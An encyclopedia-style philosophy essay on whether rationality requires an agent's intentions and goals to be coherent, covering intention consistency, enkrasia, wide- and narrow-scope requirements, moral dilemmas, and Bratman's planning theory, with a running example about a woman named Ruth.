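# Must a Rational Agent's Intentions and Goals Be Coherent?

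## Intentions, desires and the requirements of coherence

A coherence requirement is a supposed demand of rationality that an agent's attitudes fit together in a certain way, whatever reasons the agent has for each of them. The most familiar one governs belief. Nearly everyone thinks it is irrational to believe something and its opposite at once. Many philosophers hold that similar requirements govern intentions. Others doubt that such requirements exist or that anyone has reason to obey them. The dispute took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s.

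Suppose Ruth wants to spend Saturday in the mountains and also wants to spend it by the sea, a long drive away. There is nothing odd about having both desires. But if she intends to spend Saturday in the mountains and also intends to spend it by the sea, knowing that she cannot do both, something seems to have gone wrong, even if either trip would be a good way to spend the day. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as parts of larger plans, used a similar case in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He may want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, and still be rational. If he intended both, he would be open to criticism.

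An intention is a commitment to do something, and it controls conduct. Suppose Ruth intends to go to the sea on Saturday. If she still intends to when the day comes, and is able to, she goes or at least tries to. Her intention also guides further planning. During the week she looks up trains and turns down a lunch in town because she has decided to go to the sea. A desire need not do any of this, and Ruth could want to see the sea for years without ever looking up a train. Malle and Knobe (2001), who proposed a psychological theory of how people distinguish such states, observed that English speakers use "wish", "hope" and "want" for desires, and "decide", "plan" and "intend" for intentions.

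The word "intention" has other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists three: an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and the doing of something intentionally. The debate over coherence turns mainly on intentions for the future, which most philosophers now treat as states of mind. (A minority think that to intend a thing is already to be on the way to doing it.)

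A goal is a state that an agent works to bring about. Philosophers disagree about whether every such goal is an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who believes that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car, which she is unwilling to do. She also thinks there is a very small chance of making it by bike. It may be better to say that she has the goal of arriving on time than that she intends to. This matters because a rule that forbids conflicting intentions may not forbid conflicting goals.

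Preferences rank options against each other, and they can be incoherent before a person intends anything. In *What is (in)coherence?*, the philosopher Alex Worsnip describes a man with a free Saturday who would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because he can then stay in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch old television episodes, because choosing television over the shelter seems callous. If he also prefers television to working on the article, his preferences are circular.

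### Four requirements

Four supposed requirements on intention come up throughout the literature. Each forbids a combination of attitudes.

| Requirement | Forbidden combination | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention consistency | Intending X, intending Y, and believing that one cannot do both | Ruth intends to spend Saturday in the mountains, intends to spend it by the sea, and believes she cannot do both |
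| Means-end coherence | Intending an end, believing that one must intend a certain means to reach it, and not intending that means | Ruth intends to go to the sea, believes she will get there only if she now intends to book a ticket, and does not intend to book one |
| Intention-belief consistency | Intending X and believing that one will not do X | Ruth intends to swim on Saturday and believes that she will not swim |
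| Enkrasia | Believing that one ought to do X and not intending X | Ruth believes she ought to visit her father on Saturday and does not intend to |

Intention consistency depends on where Ruth believes the mountains and the coast are, not on where they actually are. If she wrongly thinks that the mountains run down to the coast, she can intend both trips without violating the requirement, even though she won't be able to carry out both. She does violate it if she intends both trips while wrongly thinking that the mountains and the coast are too far apart for her to make both.

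The requirement of means-end coherence must be worded carefully, because simpler wordings would count rational people as incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through several. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska and knows that flying would get her there need not intend to fly, since she may intend to take a cheaper boat. The requirement must therefore apply only when the agent believes that the means is necessary. Even that is too broad, because a dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that she cannot do it without causing pain, yet she need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether she intends the pain or not. The agent must instead believe that *intending* the means is necessary, as it is for the dentist's use of her instruments. She must also believe that she has to intend the means now. A new doctoral student who intends to earn the degree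 knows that she must one day intend to hand in the final paperwork, but she can trust herself to form that intention when the day comes. Joseph Raz, one of the main critics of these requirements, noted that with all these conditions, means-end incoherence may rarely occur.

Intention-belief consistency forbids intending to do something while believing that one will not do it, but it does not require believing that one will. Bratman imagines that he intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, knowing that once on his bike he tends to ride on absent-mindedly. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he will not, so he meets the requirement. Some philosophers hold that nobody can intend to do something without believing that he will do it, and Bratman offers the bookstore case as evidence against them. His own requirement combines intention consistency with intention-belief consistency: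 other things equal, it should be possible for an agent to carry out her whole plan while her beliefs are true.

Enkrasia takes its name from the Greek for self-command, and violating it is akrasia, or weakness of will. The "ought" here is all-things-considered, so if Ruth thinks a visit would be kind but that other things matter more this weekend, she can stay away without being akratic.

### Coherence and responding to reasons

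A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, belief or intention. When Ruth wonders whether to go to the sea, she weighs reasons such as the forecast, the fare and the friend who lives there. Whether her attitudes cohere is a separate matter. Philosophers often call coherence "structural" rationality and responsiveness to reasons "substantive" rationality.

A person can be coherent and have no good reason for what she does. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, intends to start one, knows that he must press a certain button, and intends to press it. His attitudes fit together very well, but on any view that ties reasons to value, he ought not to intend any of this. The same problem can arise when the goal is harmless. A woman who intends to drink a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for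 gin is coherent if she intends to mix it with tonic, but given the facts, she has no reason to.

Someone who intends to stake her life savings on a horse race ignores strong reasons, but her attitudes may still be coherent. Even when a combination of attitudes is bad, the only problem may be that reasons don't support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to go to a job interview tomorrow and also intends to wear swim shorts tomorrow. Each intention might be sensible alone. Having both is foolish, but they are consistent, since he can carry out both.

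An observer can tell that someone's intentions are incoherent without knowing whether she has good reason for them. To judge whether she has good reason to go to medical school, the observer must know her chances, the cost, and whether she would like being a doctor. The observer needs none of this to see that she is incoherent if she intends to go, believes that going requires her to intend now to take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. People who disagree completely about the worth of her aim can still agree that she is incoherent.

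Some philosophers think that both sides of the distinction come down to reasons. On their proposal, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it guarantees that at least one of them goes against the agent's reasons. This explains why contradictory beliefs are incoherent, since the evidence can never adequately support both. Ruth's plans for Saturday are harder to explain. Her reasons may permit her to intend to go to the mountains and equally permit her to intend to go to the sea, so neither intention is a mistake on its own, yet she seems irrational if she has both. Benjamin Kiesewetter, who defends the proposal, answers a similar objection about means and ends by arguing that an agent who keeps an intention she will not carry out risks wasting time and effort on it. This explains every breach only if that risk is always present. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, reject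 the proposal and argue that structural rationality cannot be identified with responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

### Wide and narrow scope

Suppose Ruth intends to go to the sea and believes that she will get there only if she now intends to book a ticket, but does not intend to book one. She breaches means-end coherence. She could restore it by forming the intention to book, giving up her intention to go, or revising her belief, perhaps after learning that a neighbour is driving to the coast.

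A wide-scope requirement forbids the combination, so any of these changes satisfies it. Under a narrow-scope requirement, the agent must have, or must drop, one particular attitude. Given Ruth's end and her belief, the narrow-scope version of means-end coherence requires her to intend to book.

Enkrasia shows the difference in its simplest form. B stands for the belief that one ought to do X, I for the intention to do X, and R(...) for "rationality requires that ...".

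- Narrow scope: B → R(I). If Ruth believes that she ought to do X, rationality requires her to intend X.
- Wide scope: R(B → I). Rationality requires that Ruth either intend X or not believe that she ought to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to wipe out all human life. The narrow rule, together with the fact that she believes this, entails that rationality requires her to intend to do it. If everyone has reason to do what rationality requires, Ava has given herself a reason for mass murder merely by believing that she ought to commit it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most regard it as unacceptable. The wide rule does not have this consequence, because Ava can satisfy it by dropping the belief. Deriving the same result from the wide rule would take an extra principle, which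 many philosophers reject: whenever p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, rationality requires q.

Defenders of narrow scope object in turn that the wide rule allows poor reasoning. Suppose Ruth believes that she ought to visit her father, notices that she has no intention of going, and for that reason alone stops believing that she ought to. She now satisfies the wide rule, but this seems much worse than forming the intention because she has the belief. Wide-scopers reply that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others, so the rule against having the belief without the intention does not also have to exclude Ruth's reasoning.

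The narrow reading faces a particular difficulty with intention consistency, because neither intention has priority over the other. If Ruth's intention to go to the mountains, with her belief that she cannot do both, requires her not to intend to go to the sea, then her intention to go to the sea equally requires her not to intend to go to the mountains. While she has both intentions, she is required to drop both, though dropping either would be enough to restore consistency. A wide-scope requirement asks only that she give up one of the intentions or the belief that they conflict. Which she gives up can then depend on her reasons. If snow is forecast in the mountains, she has reason to keep the trip to the sea.

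### Three questions about the requirements

A rule can have the right form without being a genuine requirement of rationality. Worsnip gives the example of a rule against hoping that something is true while being 60 per cent confident that it is, which nobody thinks is a requirement of rationality. Philosophers usually test proposed requirements by looking for counterexamples.

That method assumes strict liability, the view that anyone who breaches a genuine requirement of rationality is irrational, however good their excuse. One clear case of a person who breaches a rule without being irrational then shows that the rule, at least as worded, is not genuine. The best-known test case concerns belief. An author believes each claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she may know it, yet she seems more sensible than an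 author who thinks herself infallible. Some philosophers conclude that her beliefs are incoherent but supported by her evidence. Others, including Worsnip, deny that she is incoherent, in which case the simple rule against inconsistent beliefs needs narrower wording. Another difficulty is that revising one's attitudes takes time. If Ruth learns at noon that the road between the mountains and the coast has closed, she will need a moment to sort out her plans, and it is harsh to call her irrational for that moment.

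Under strict liability, anyone who accepts a requirement as genuine must hold that the combinations it forbids are irrational. But someone can judge such a combination irrational without accepting a general requirement. The philosopher Daniel Fogal, for example, thinks that attitudes put pressure on one another in varying degrees, and that whether an attitude is rational depends on how the pressures balance out. On his view, Ruth's two intentions may well be irrational together, even though there is no exceptionless law against combining them.

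If rationality is coherence, it remains open whether people have any reason to be rational, as Kiesewetter points out in *Review of Fitting Things Together*. The question does not arise if rationality consists in responding to reasons, because nobody needs a further reason to do what the balance of reasons already supports. A requirement can exist without giving anyone a reason to comply with it. Victorian etiquette, for example, contained real rules that a historian can get right or wrong, but a person today who ignores them need not be ignoring any reason. Worsnip notes that the comparison is limited, because etiquette rests on convention and coherence does not appear to. Niko Kolodny, the leading sceptic about reasons to be coherent, at one time accepted versions of enkrasia as genuine requirements while denying that people necessarily have reason to comply with them.

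Those who think there is a reason to be coherent may make the strong claim that this reason is always decisive, so that one always ought to be coherent, or the weaker claim that there is always some reason, which other considerations may outweigh. In *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) adopt the weaker standard: for every response that rationality requires, there must necessarily be some reason to have it. Even this standard is demanding, since a reason that is present only on most occasions would not meet it.

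## Which conflicts make an agent incoherent

Ruth's conflicting plans for Saturday seem incoherent, but her conflicting desires do not. Other conflicts are harder to classify. Suppose Ruth has promised to take her father to hospital for an operation and to attend a friend's wedding, and the hospital then moves the operation to the wedding day. She has two duties and cannot carry out both. Or suppose she loves her brother and also resents him for leaving her to look after their father alone.

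Testing proposed requirements one at a time is laborious. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) counts at least 25 in print and argues that it would be better to look for a feature they all share.

### Attitudes that do not survive inspection

If Ruth said that she intends to go to the mountains on Saturday, intends to go to the sea on Saturday, and knows she cannot do both, she would sound as if she were joking. If she insisted that she meant it, a listener would probably conclude that she had not made up her mind and only wanted to make each trip. Nobody would be puzzled if she said that she wanted to make each trip and knew she could not make both.

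Worsnip builds his account of incoherence on this difference. He proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. A combination that only Ruth found hard to keep up, because of some quirk, would therefore not be incoherent. Full transparency means that the agent knows she has the attitudes and has them consciously in mind, without deceiving herself. She need not know that they break any rule.

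Part of what makes a state an intention is that the agent is disposed to drop it, or to change something else, once she sees that it conflicts with her other plans. A desire does not require this disposition, which is why conflicting desires do not make an agent incoherent.

People can still be incoherent on this account, because they often don't consider their attitudes together. Worsnip imagines someone who knows that a friend's partner is cheating on her and intends to tell her. Today is the last chance to do so, and the only way is to phone. Perhaps because the call would be awkward, the person never considers these thoughts together and never forms the intention to phone.

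One possible objection is that someone could sincerely and knowingly report an incoherent combination of attitudes. Some philosophers hold that certain contradictions are true, and one of them might claim to believe both a sentence and its negation. Worsnip replies that any theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their own beliefs. He adds that whoever finds this philosopher's beliefs easy to understand will probably also doubt that they are incoherent. The reply is fair, but it makes the account hard to refute, since a defender can always say that the person misdescribed the attitude or that the coherence requirement was not genuine.

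Daoust tries to get around this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, although she cannot be both without being a bank teller. Daoust reports that more than 80 per cent made this error in every version of the study, even with only those two statements to compare. They knew what they had just judged, so Worsnip must say either that they were not incoherent or that their judgements were hidden from them, and Daoust finds both answers implausible. But the experiment concerned degrees of belief and does not show that people can knowingly keep two intentions that they believe they cannot both carry out.

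Worsnip himself accepts that people can be knowingly akratic. Someone may clearly believe that she ought to give most of her earnings to charity without intending to do so. He concludes that incoherence comes in degrees, and that in akrasia the disposition to revise is weak enough that other things can block it.

### Attitudes that one world could satisfy

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, think that Worsnip's disposition to revise is a reliable sign of incoherence but does not explain what incoherence is. A person who notices that she believes both a thing and its opposite sees that she must give one up and reasons about which, rather than losing one automatically. If she revises her beliefs because she sees that they are incoherent, the disposition to revise them cannot be what makes them incoherent. This objection has less force against Worsnip's later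 book, where he offers the disposition as a test for incoherence, since a test need not explain what it detects.

In Fullhart and Martinez's view, what such a person notices is that her beliefs cannot both be true. They generalise this to other attitudes. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention is satisfied when the agent carries it out. A set of attitudes is coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world in which

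1. every attitude in the set is satisfied, and
2. the agent's psychology is still as described, including any attitude that she lacks.

Ruth's plans for Saturday fail the first condition because there is no possible world where she goes to both the mountains and the sea and her belief that she cannot do both is true. The second condition covers missing attitudes, such as when Ruth violates means-end coherence by not intending to book her ticket to the sea. In any world where she gets there and her belief about the ticket is true, she intends to book it. Her psychology in any such world therefore differs from her actual psychology, so she is incoherent.

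Desires are a problem for this account. If a desire is satisfied when the agent gets what she wants, then no single world satisfies Ruth's desire for the mountains, her desire for the sea, and her belief that she cannot have both. The account would therefore make her desires as incoherent as her intentions.

Fullhart and Martinez reply that many conflicting desires are instrumental. Each consists of a desire for something else and a belief about what would help to get it. Ruth may want to go to the mountains because she wants exercise, and to the sea because she wants to see her friend there. Her desires cohere because in some possible world she gets her exercise, sees her friend, and her beliefs about both trips are true.

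Fullhart and Martinez accept that people who want incompatible things for their own sake are incoherent. Their examples are someone who wants sleep more than fun and also wants fun more than sleep, and someone who wants, all things considered, both to leave a party and to stay. These people seem incoherent, but that may be because their rankings or verdicts are contradictory. Ruth could love the mountains and the sea for their own sakes without ranking either first, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with her. On their reasoning, a football supporter would also be incoherent if he wanted his team to win for its own sake and believed that it would lose.

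They also offer a reply that avoids these results. Perhaps a desire is satisfied when its object really is desirable, whether or not the agent gets it. A day in the mountains and a day by the sea can each be desirable in its own way, and a win can be desirable even if the team loses. Only a stronger combination of desires would be incoherent, such as desiring each day as the better one overall. This reply gives more plausible verdicts, but it relies on a disputed theory of desire. On the more usual view, a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to change to fit a desire.

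Akrasia raises the opposite problem. If Ruth believes that she ought to visit her father but does not intend to, her belief can be true while her intentions stay as they are, so she is not incoherent on this account. Fullhart and Martinez are willing to say that akrasia is not incoherence. Alternatively, they suggest that perhaps nobody can judge that she ought to do something without intending to do it. In that case, someone who intends the opposite of what she thinks she ought to do has two conflicting intentions.

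### Duties that clash

Ruth believes that she ought to be at the hospital, that she ought to be at the wedding, and that she cannot be at both. On Fullhart and Martinez's account, these beliefs are coherent only if they could all be true. Whether Ruth's beliefs are coherent therefore depends on whether duties can really conflict.

Bernard Williams argued that they can in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, which compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true learns that at least one is false, and she stops believing it once she decides which it is. Discovering that she cannot satisfy both of two desires does not show that either is mistaken, and the one she does not act on may persist as regret for what she missed. Williams thought that duties resemble desires in this respect. Ruth may be sure that she was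 right to go to the hospital and still think that she failed to do something she ought to have done. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, quotes his warning that this differs from the regret of someone who merely had to do something distressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he thought rationality requires people to regard conflicts of belief, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately eliminable.

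The argument from regret is incomplete. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, points out that Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. Ruth's regret shows that she still cares about her promise to her friend, but not that she still had a duty to keep it. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) notes that a person may owe an apology even for doing the right thing.

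There is also an argument that conflicts of duty are impossible, because they lead to a contradiction:

1. Ruth ought to be at the hospital.
2. Ruth ought to be at the wedding.
3. Ruth cannot be at both.
4. Ruth ought to be at both. (This follows from 1 and 2 by agglomeration, the principle that if one ought to do each of two things, one ought to do both.)
5. It is not the case that Ruth ought to be at both. (This follows from 3 if "ought" implies "can".)

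Williams rejected agglomeration. On his view, Ruth ought to do each thing, but it does not follow that she ought to do both, just as she can do each but cannot do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, objects that people need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. Suppose that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and that, as a pacifist, he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform alternative service, but in standard logics of obligation the proof has to combine the two duties. Beirlaen would therefore keep agglomeration only when the agent can do both things. This seems to allow Smith's reasoning without making Ruth's beliefs incoherent. Others think even this gives up too much. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) argues that the usual reasons for believing in dilemmas are insufficient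 and that an adequate moral theory must rule them out.

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that a moral code can be consistent even if it produces conflicting duties. She defines a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances of that world. Greenspan (1983) recounts her example of a doctor with two patients who need him equally, where he ought to save each but cannot save both. The rules that require him to save each are still consistent, because there are possible worlds in which his patients never need him at the same time.

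A single rule can produce a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will die. She has the same duty to each child, and the rule behind that duty is still consistent by Marcus's definition. Williams describes a man whose principles would fail Marcus's test. The man thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and that he ought to go foxhunting, and he could not comply with both principles in any possible world.

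It is less clear whether Marcus's doctor faces a real dilemma. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* holds that choosing among equally needy people is not a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on one's help, since withholding a benefit is not always wrong. For the choice to be a dilemma, the doctor would need a duty to each patient, like the duties Ruth has because of her promises.

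Ruth's moral principles may be consistent by Marcus's definition, but that does not make it coherent for her to intend to be in both places. Her plans for the mountains and the sea would also be consistent by this definition, since there is a possible world in which the mountains stand beside the sea. Those plans are still incoherent because she believes that she cannot actually make both trips.

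Ruth's duties can also prevent her from satisfying every requirement on intention. Suppose she believes that she ought, all things considered, to be at the hospital, and believes the same of the wedding. She breaches intention consistency if she intends to be at both, and enkrasia if she leaves out either intention. To satisfy both requirements, she must give up one of her beliefs. She might decide that each promise makes a genuine moral claim on her but does not yet settle what she ought to do all things considered. She can then intend to go to the hospital and still think that she owed it to her friend to be at the wedding. This view keeps much of Williams's comparison with desire and is compatible with intention consistency.

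### Attitudes that have nothing to do with each other

Both accounts of coherence treat attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent. In Fogal, in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, the objection is that attitudes may also fail to fit together because they are unrelated. He illustrates this with three siblings:

| Sibling | Beliefs | How they are related |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | He is Superman; Superman can fly; he himself cannot fly | They clash |
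| Tim | He is Superman; Superman can fly; he himself can fly | They fit together |
| Tam | She does not care about Superman; Superman can fly; Superman loves pasta | They neither clash nor fit together |

Tim's beliefs are absurd, but they support one another, whereas Tam's do not. We cannot explain this difference with an account of coherence based only on clashes between beliefs.

Fogal explains the difference by the pressure that attitudes put on one another. Ruth intends to go to the sea and believes she must book a ticket to get there. Together, these attitudes support an intention to book. Her intention to buy groceries neither supports nor opposes it. If she also intends to go to the mountains but believes she cannot do both, each intention, combined with that belief, opposes the other. She has to change something, but the pressure need not favour any particular change.

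Worsnip answers, as Fogal reports it, that he is concerned only with the absence of clashes. In *Coherence*, Worsnip keeps to this narrower notion because an observer can often recognise a clash from its pattern alone, whatever the attitudes are about, while whether attitudes support each other usually depends on their content and on the circumstances. For example, the belief that the cat has muddy paws fits well with the belief that it has been outside, but not if there is a tub of mud indoors. The narrower notion is enough for intention consistency, which forbids Ruth from having clashing plans but does not require her plans to form a whole.

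### Love mixed with resentment

On Worsnip's account, Ruth does not seem incoherent for both loving and resenting her brother. She can say that she does both without anyone suspecting that she misunderstands love or resentment. For Fullhart and Martinez, whether she is coherent depends on what would satisfy each feeling. If her love includes wanting him to be happy, and her resentment includes believing that he treated her unfairly and wanting him to admit it, a single possible world can satisfy all of these attitudes. If her resentment also includes wanting him to be unhappy for its own sake, she is incoherent, at least on the view that a desire is satisfied only when one gets what one wants.

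In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) and *The Faintest Passion* (1992), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an ideal of wholeheartedness. A wholehearted person may have conflicting desires, but she has settled which of them she stands behind. If Ruth stands behind her love and would rather not feel her resentment, she can be wholehearted despite feeling both. She is ambivalent, in Frankfurt's sense, if she stands partly behind each feeling and is divided over which should guide her. He thought this ambivalence was a defect of the will, because whichever feeling she acts on, she acts against something she endorses.

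A person can be wholehearted and still fail Fullhart and Martinez's test. They note that on their account, someone who wants to have a desire she lacks is incoherent, because her wish can be satisfied only in a world where her psychology is different. By the same reasoning, if Ruth wants for its own sake to feel no resentment now, she is incoherent as long as she feels it. If she is ambivalent and has no wish to lose either feeling, she is not incoherent for this reason.

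Patricia Marino defends ambivalence in *Ambivalence, Valuational Inconsistency, and the Divided Self* (2011), arguing that inconsistent values need be neither irrational nor self-undermining. She takes a person's values to be inconsistent when no possible world could contain everything the person values. Other conflicts arise only from circumstances. Someone devoted to her work and to her children may often have to neglect one for the other, though in a luckier world she would have time for both. Few people would think something is wrong with her will. If her values conflicted in every possible world, she might still face much the same choices and suffer much the same losses.

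Ruth may also have good reason for both feelings. If her brother was kind to her when they were children and later left her to cope alone, she could become wholehearted only by playing down something he did.

Frankfurt has a better case when ambivalence stops a person from following through on anything. If Ruth keeps inviting her brother to stay and then cancelling, she gets neither his company nor any peace from him. Some philosophers think that a person this divided governs herself less well, and that this is a reason to be coherent. But Ruth could stop cancelling while still feeling both ways about him. She violates intention consistency only if she intends both to have him to stay at Christmas and to avoid him then, while believing that she cannot do both.

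## Two arguments that intentions must be consistent

Philosophers give two main explanations of why Ruth should not intend both to have her brother to stay at Christmas and to avoid him then. Bratman argues that people use intentions to settle matters in advance, so that they and others can plan around the decision, and that conflicting intentions can't serve this purpose. Cognitivists, including Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, hold that someone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, so anyone with conflicting intentions also has conflicting beliefs.

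### Planning with limited time

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions days or months ahead, when they could in principle wait and decide at the moment of action. Thinking takes time, and there may be too little of it when that moment comes. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities. If Ruth decides on Monday to go to the sea on Saturday, her friend there can keep the day free, and Ruth can leave her shopping until Sunday.

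Most plans are partial. They settle an end but leave many details for the planner to fill in as the time approaches. In Bratman's example, he is staying at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

1. He settles on the flight. He has not decided how to get to the airport, but his spouse can already plan to meet him when he lands.
2. His plan now gives him a problem to solve, because he needs some way of reaching the airport. If he kept the intention to fly but never settled on the means he believed he needed, he would violate means-end coherence.
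3. He could take the afternoon limousine, a cab or a bus. He already plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, so he drops the limousine without weighing its merits. Bratman calls this the filter of admissibility: a person's existing intentions exclude options that do not fit with them.
4. He compares the cab and the bus for speed, convenience and cost.
5. Suppose he decides on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he takes one or at least tries to.

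The filter helps only if his intentions are consistent. Suppose he also intended to have dinner with his friend on Sunday evening, knowing that he would then miss the flight. His intention to fly would exclude booking a table, and his intention to have dinner would exclude taking the cab. If he respected both intentions, he could prepare for neither the flight nor the dinner. If he made both sets of arrangements, his friend and his spouse would be expecting him in different cities on the same evening. He could avoid both problems only by reconsidering how to spend Sunday evening, even though his purpose in forming an intention was to settle that question.

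Desires do not have to meet this standard, because people do not usually make arrangements based on a desire alone. If Bratman merely wanted to have dinner with his friend, he could keep wanting it in the cab.

The argument applies only to agents who need plans. In a review of Bratman's 2018 essay collection, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Elijah Millgram describes this early argument as an appeal to bounded rationality, the idea that the right way to deliberate depends partly on the deliberator's abilities and limits. An agent who could think instantly and had nobody to coordinate with would have little use for plans made in advance, and therefore little use for consistent plans.

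### The two-tier defence

Even if consistent and stable plans are useful in general, it does not follow that a person should keep to them on every occasion. In Bratman's early two-tier answer, good results justify a general habit of keeping to such plans, and the habit then justifies what the person does in a particular case.

He worked this out for the stability of intentions, meaning people's resistance to reconsidering their decisions. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre rather than to a piano concert. At the theatre she finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, though she can afford them. If she reconsidered, she might prefer the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and she may have made other plans that depend on being at the theatre. The concert may not be enough of an improvement to make up for this. She also can't stop each time to calculate whether reconsidering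 would be worthwhile, since that would use up the time she wanted to save.

She therefore relies on habit. Bratman holds that her habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on satisfying her rational desires is good enough. If she buys the ticket out of a reasonable habit, buying it is reasonable too. A friend who knows that she rarely cancels will be more willing to arrange lunch with her, and this benefit counts along with the time she saves.

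The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* extends this rationale to consistency and means-end coherence. On this view, Ruth should drop one of her trips this Saturday because she does better over the years by keeping her plans consistent.

J. J. C. Smart had already raised a problem for defences of this kind in ethics. Rule utilitarians judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose the best rules require people to keep their promises, but on one occasion breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. If someone accepts the rule only because of its consequences, it is hard to see why she should follow it here. Smart called following it anyway "rule-worship", and Millgram describes the corresponding fault in a planner as plan-worship.

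Bratman replied that a person can rely on habit only when it is not obvious to her that she would do better to reconsider. If it is obvious, even after allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering, she must reconsider unless she has reason to distrust her own judgement.

Edward McClennen argued against the restriction with a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she really intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. It will make her sick but will not kill her. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether she is capable of carrying out the intention. She will have the money by the morning, so by the afternoon she will gain nothing by drinking. If she always abandons a plan when it is obviously better to do so, she will abandon this one and therefore cannot pass the test. McClennen concluded that she should adopt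 a policy of sticking to such plans, and then drink. Bratman thinks it would be silly for her to drink, since nothing she still cares about that afternoon depends on it. (He suggests that McClennen's policy may nevertheless suit the designer of an artificial planner, who need only ask which policies work best overall.)

The same difficulty arises for consistency. If inconsistent intentions are bad only because they usually work out badly, the restricted defence gives no reason to avoid them when they obviously work out well. They seem to work out well in Bratman's Video Game, where a player aims at two targets but cannot hit both. Without the restriction, the defence implies that the player must be consistent for the sake of a habit that does not help her on this occasion.

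Even in 1992, habit was only part of Bratman's argument. He also held that a person who comes to believe she cannot do what she intends must reconsider at once, because of "a basic structural constraint on rational intention". That may be right, but it assumes a requirement of coherence without explaining why anyone should obey it. He later looked for a further reason in people's concern to govern their own lives.

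### Agglomeration

Bratman's norms for planners include agglomeration, the demand that a person's separate intentions combine into one consistent intention. Together with intention-belief consistency, it excludes Ruth's plans for Saturday:

1. Ruth intends to spend Saturday in the mountains.
2. Ruth intends to spend Saturday by the sea.
3. She must be able to combine these into an intention to do both, without irrationality. (This is agglomeration.)
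4. She believes that she will not do both.
5. If she intended to do both, she would be intending something that she believes she will not do, which is irrational.

Ruth believes that she can make either trip, so neither intention alone conflicts with her beliefs. The conflict appears only when she combines the two intentions.

Agglomeration also applies to conflicts among intentions that are consistent in pairs. John Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, describes a farmer who grows apples, oranges, plums, pears and peaches, and each day picks four of the five at random to take to market. A shopper who knows this has five separate intentions, one to buy each fruit. She could carry out any four of them, so no two conflict, but she knows she cannot carry out all five.

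Desires do not have to combine in this way. Ruth may want a day in the mountains and a day by the sea without wanting to do both on one Saturday. Williams thought that duties do not have to combine either. The case for agglomeration is stronger for intentions, because a planner expects to act on all of them. When Ruth arranges to see her friend, the visit has to fit with everything else she is going to do that day.

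Without a limit, though, the demand seems too strong. Someone who makes a hundred sensible plans for the coming year can expect at least one to fail, like the author whose preface admits to errors. It would be odd to call her irrational, and odder to tell her to cancel a plan when she doesn't know which one will fail. A defender of agglomeration could reply that the demand covers only plans that interfere with one another, as Ruth's two trips do.

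### From intentions to beliefs

Cognitivists do not have to assume that agents are short of time. Their argument about Ruth runs as follows:

1. Whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it. (Call this the belief premise.)
2. Ruth intends to spend Saturday in the mountains and intends to spend it by the sea.
3. So she believes that she will spend Saturday in the mountains and believes that she will spend it by the sea.
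4. She also believes that she cannot do both.
5. These three beliefs cannot all be true.
6. It is irrational to have beliefs that cannot all be true.
7. So it is irrational for Ruth to have both intentions while believing that she cannot do both.

The author who expects errors in her book shows that step 6 needs some qualification. But she is excused because she makes so many claims, and Ruth has only three beliefs about a single day.

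If the argument works, it explains why conflicting desires differ from conflicting intentions, since people often want things that they do not believe will happen. It also explains why intentions must be consistent with beliefs. If Ruth intended to swim on Saturday and believed that she would not, she would believe both that she would swim and that she would not. Avery Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, counts it as a further attraction that philosophers would have one set of norms to explain instead of two.

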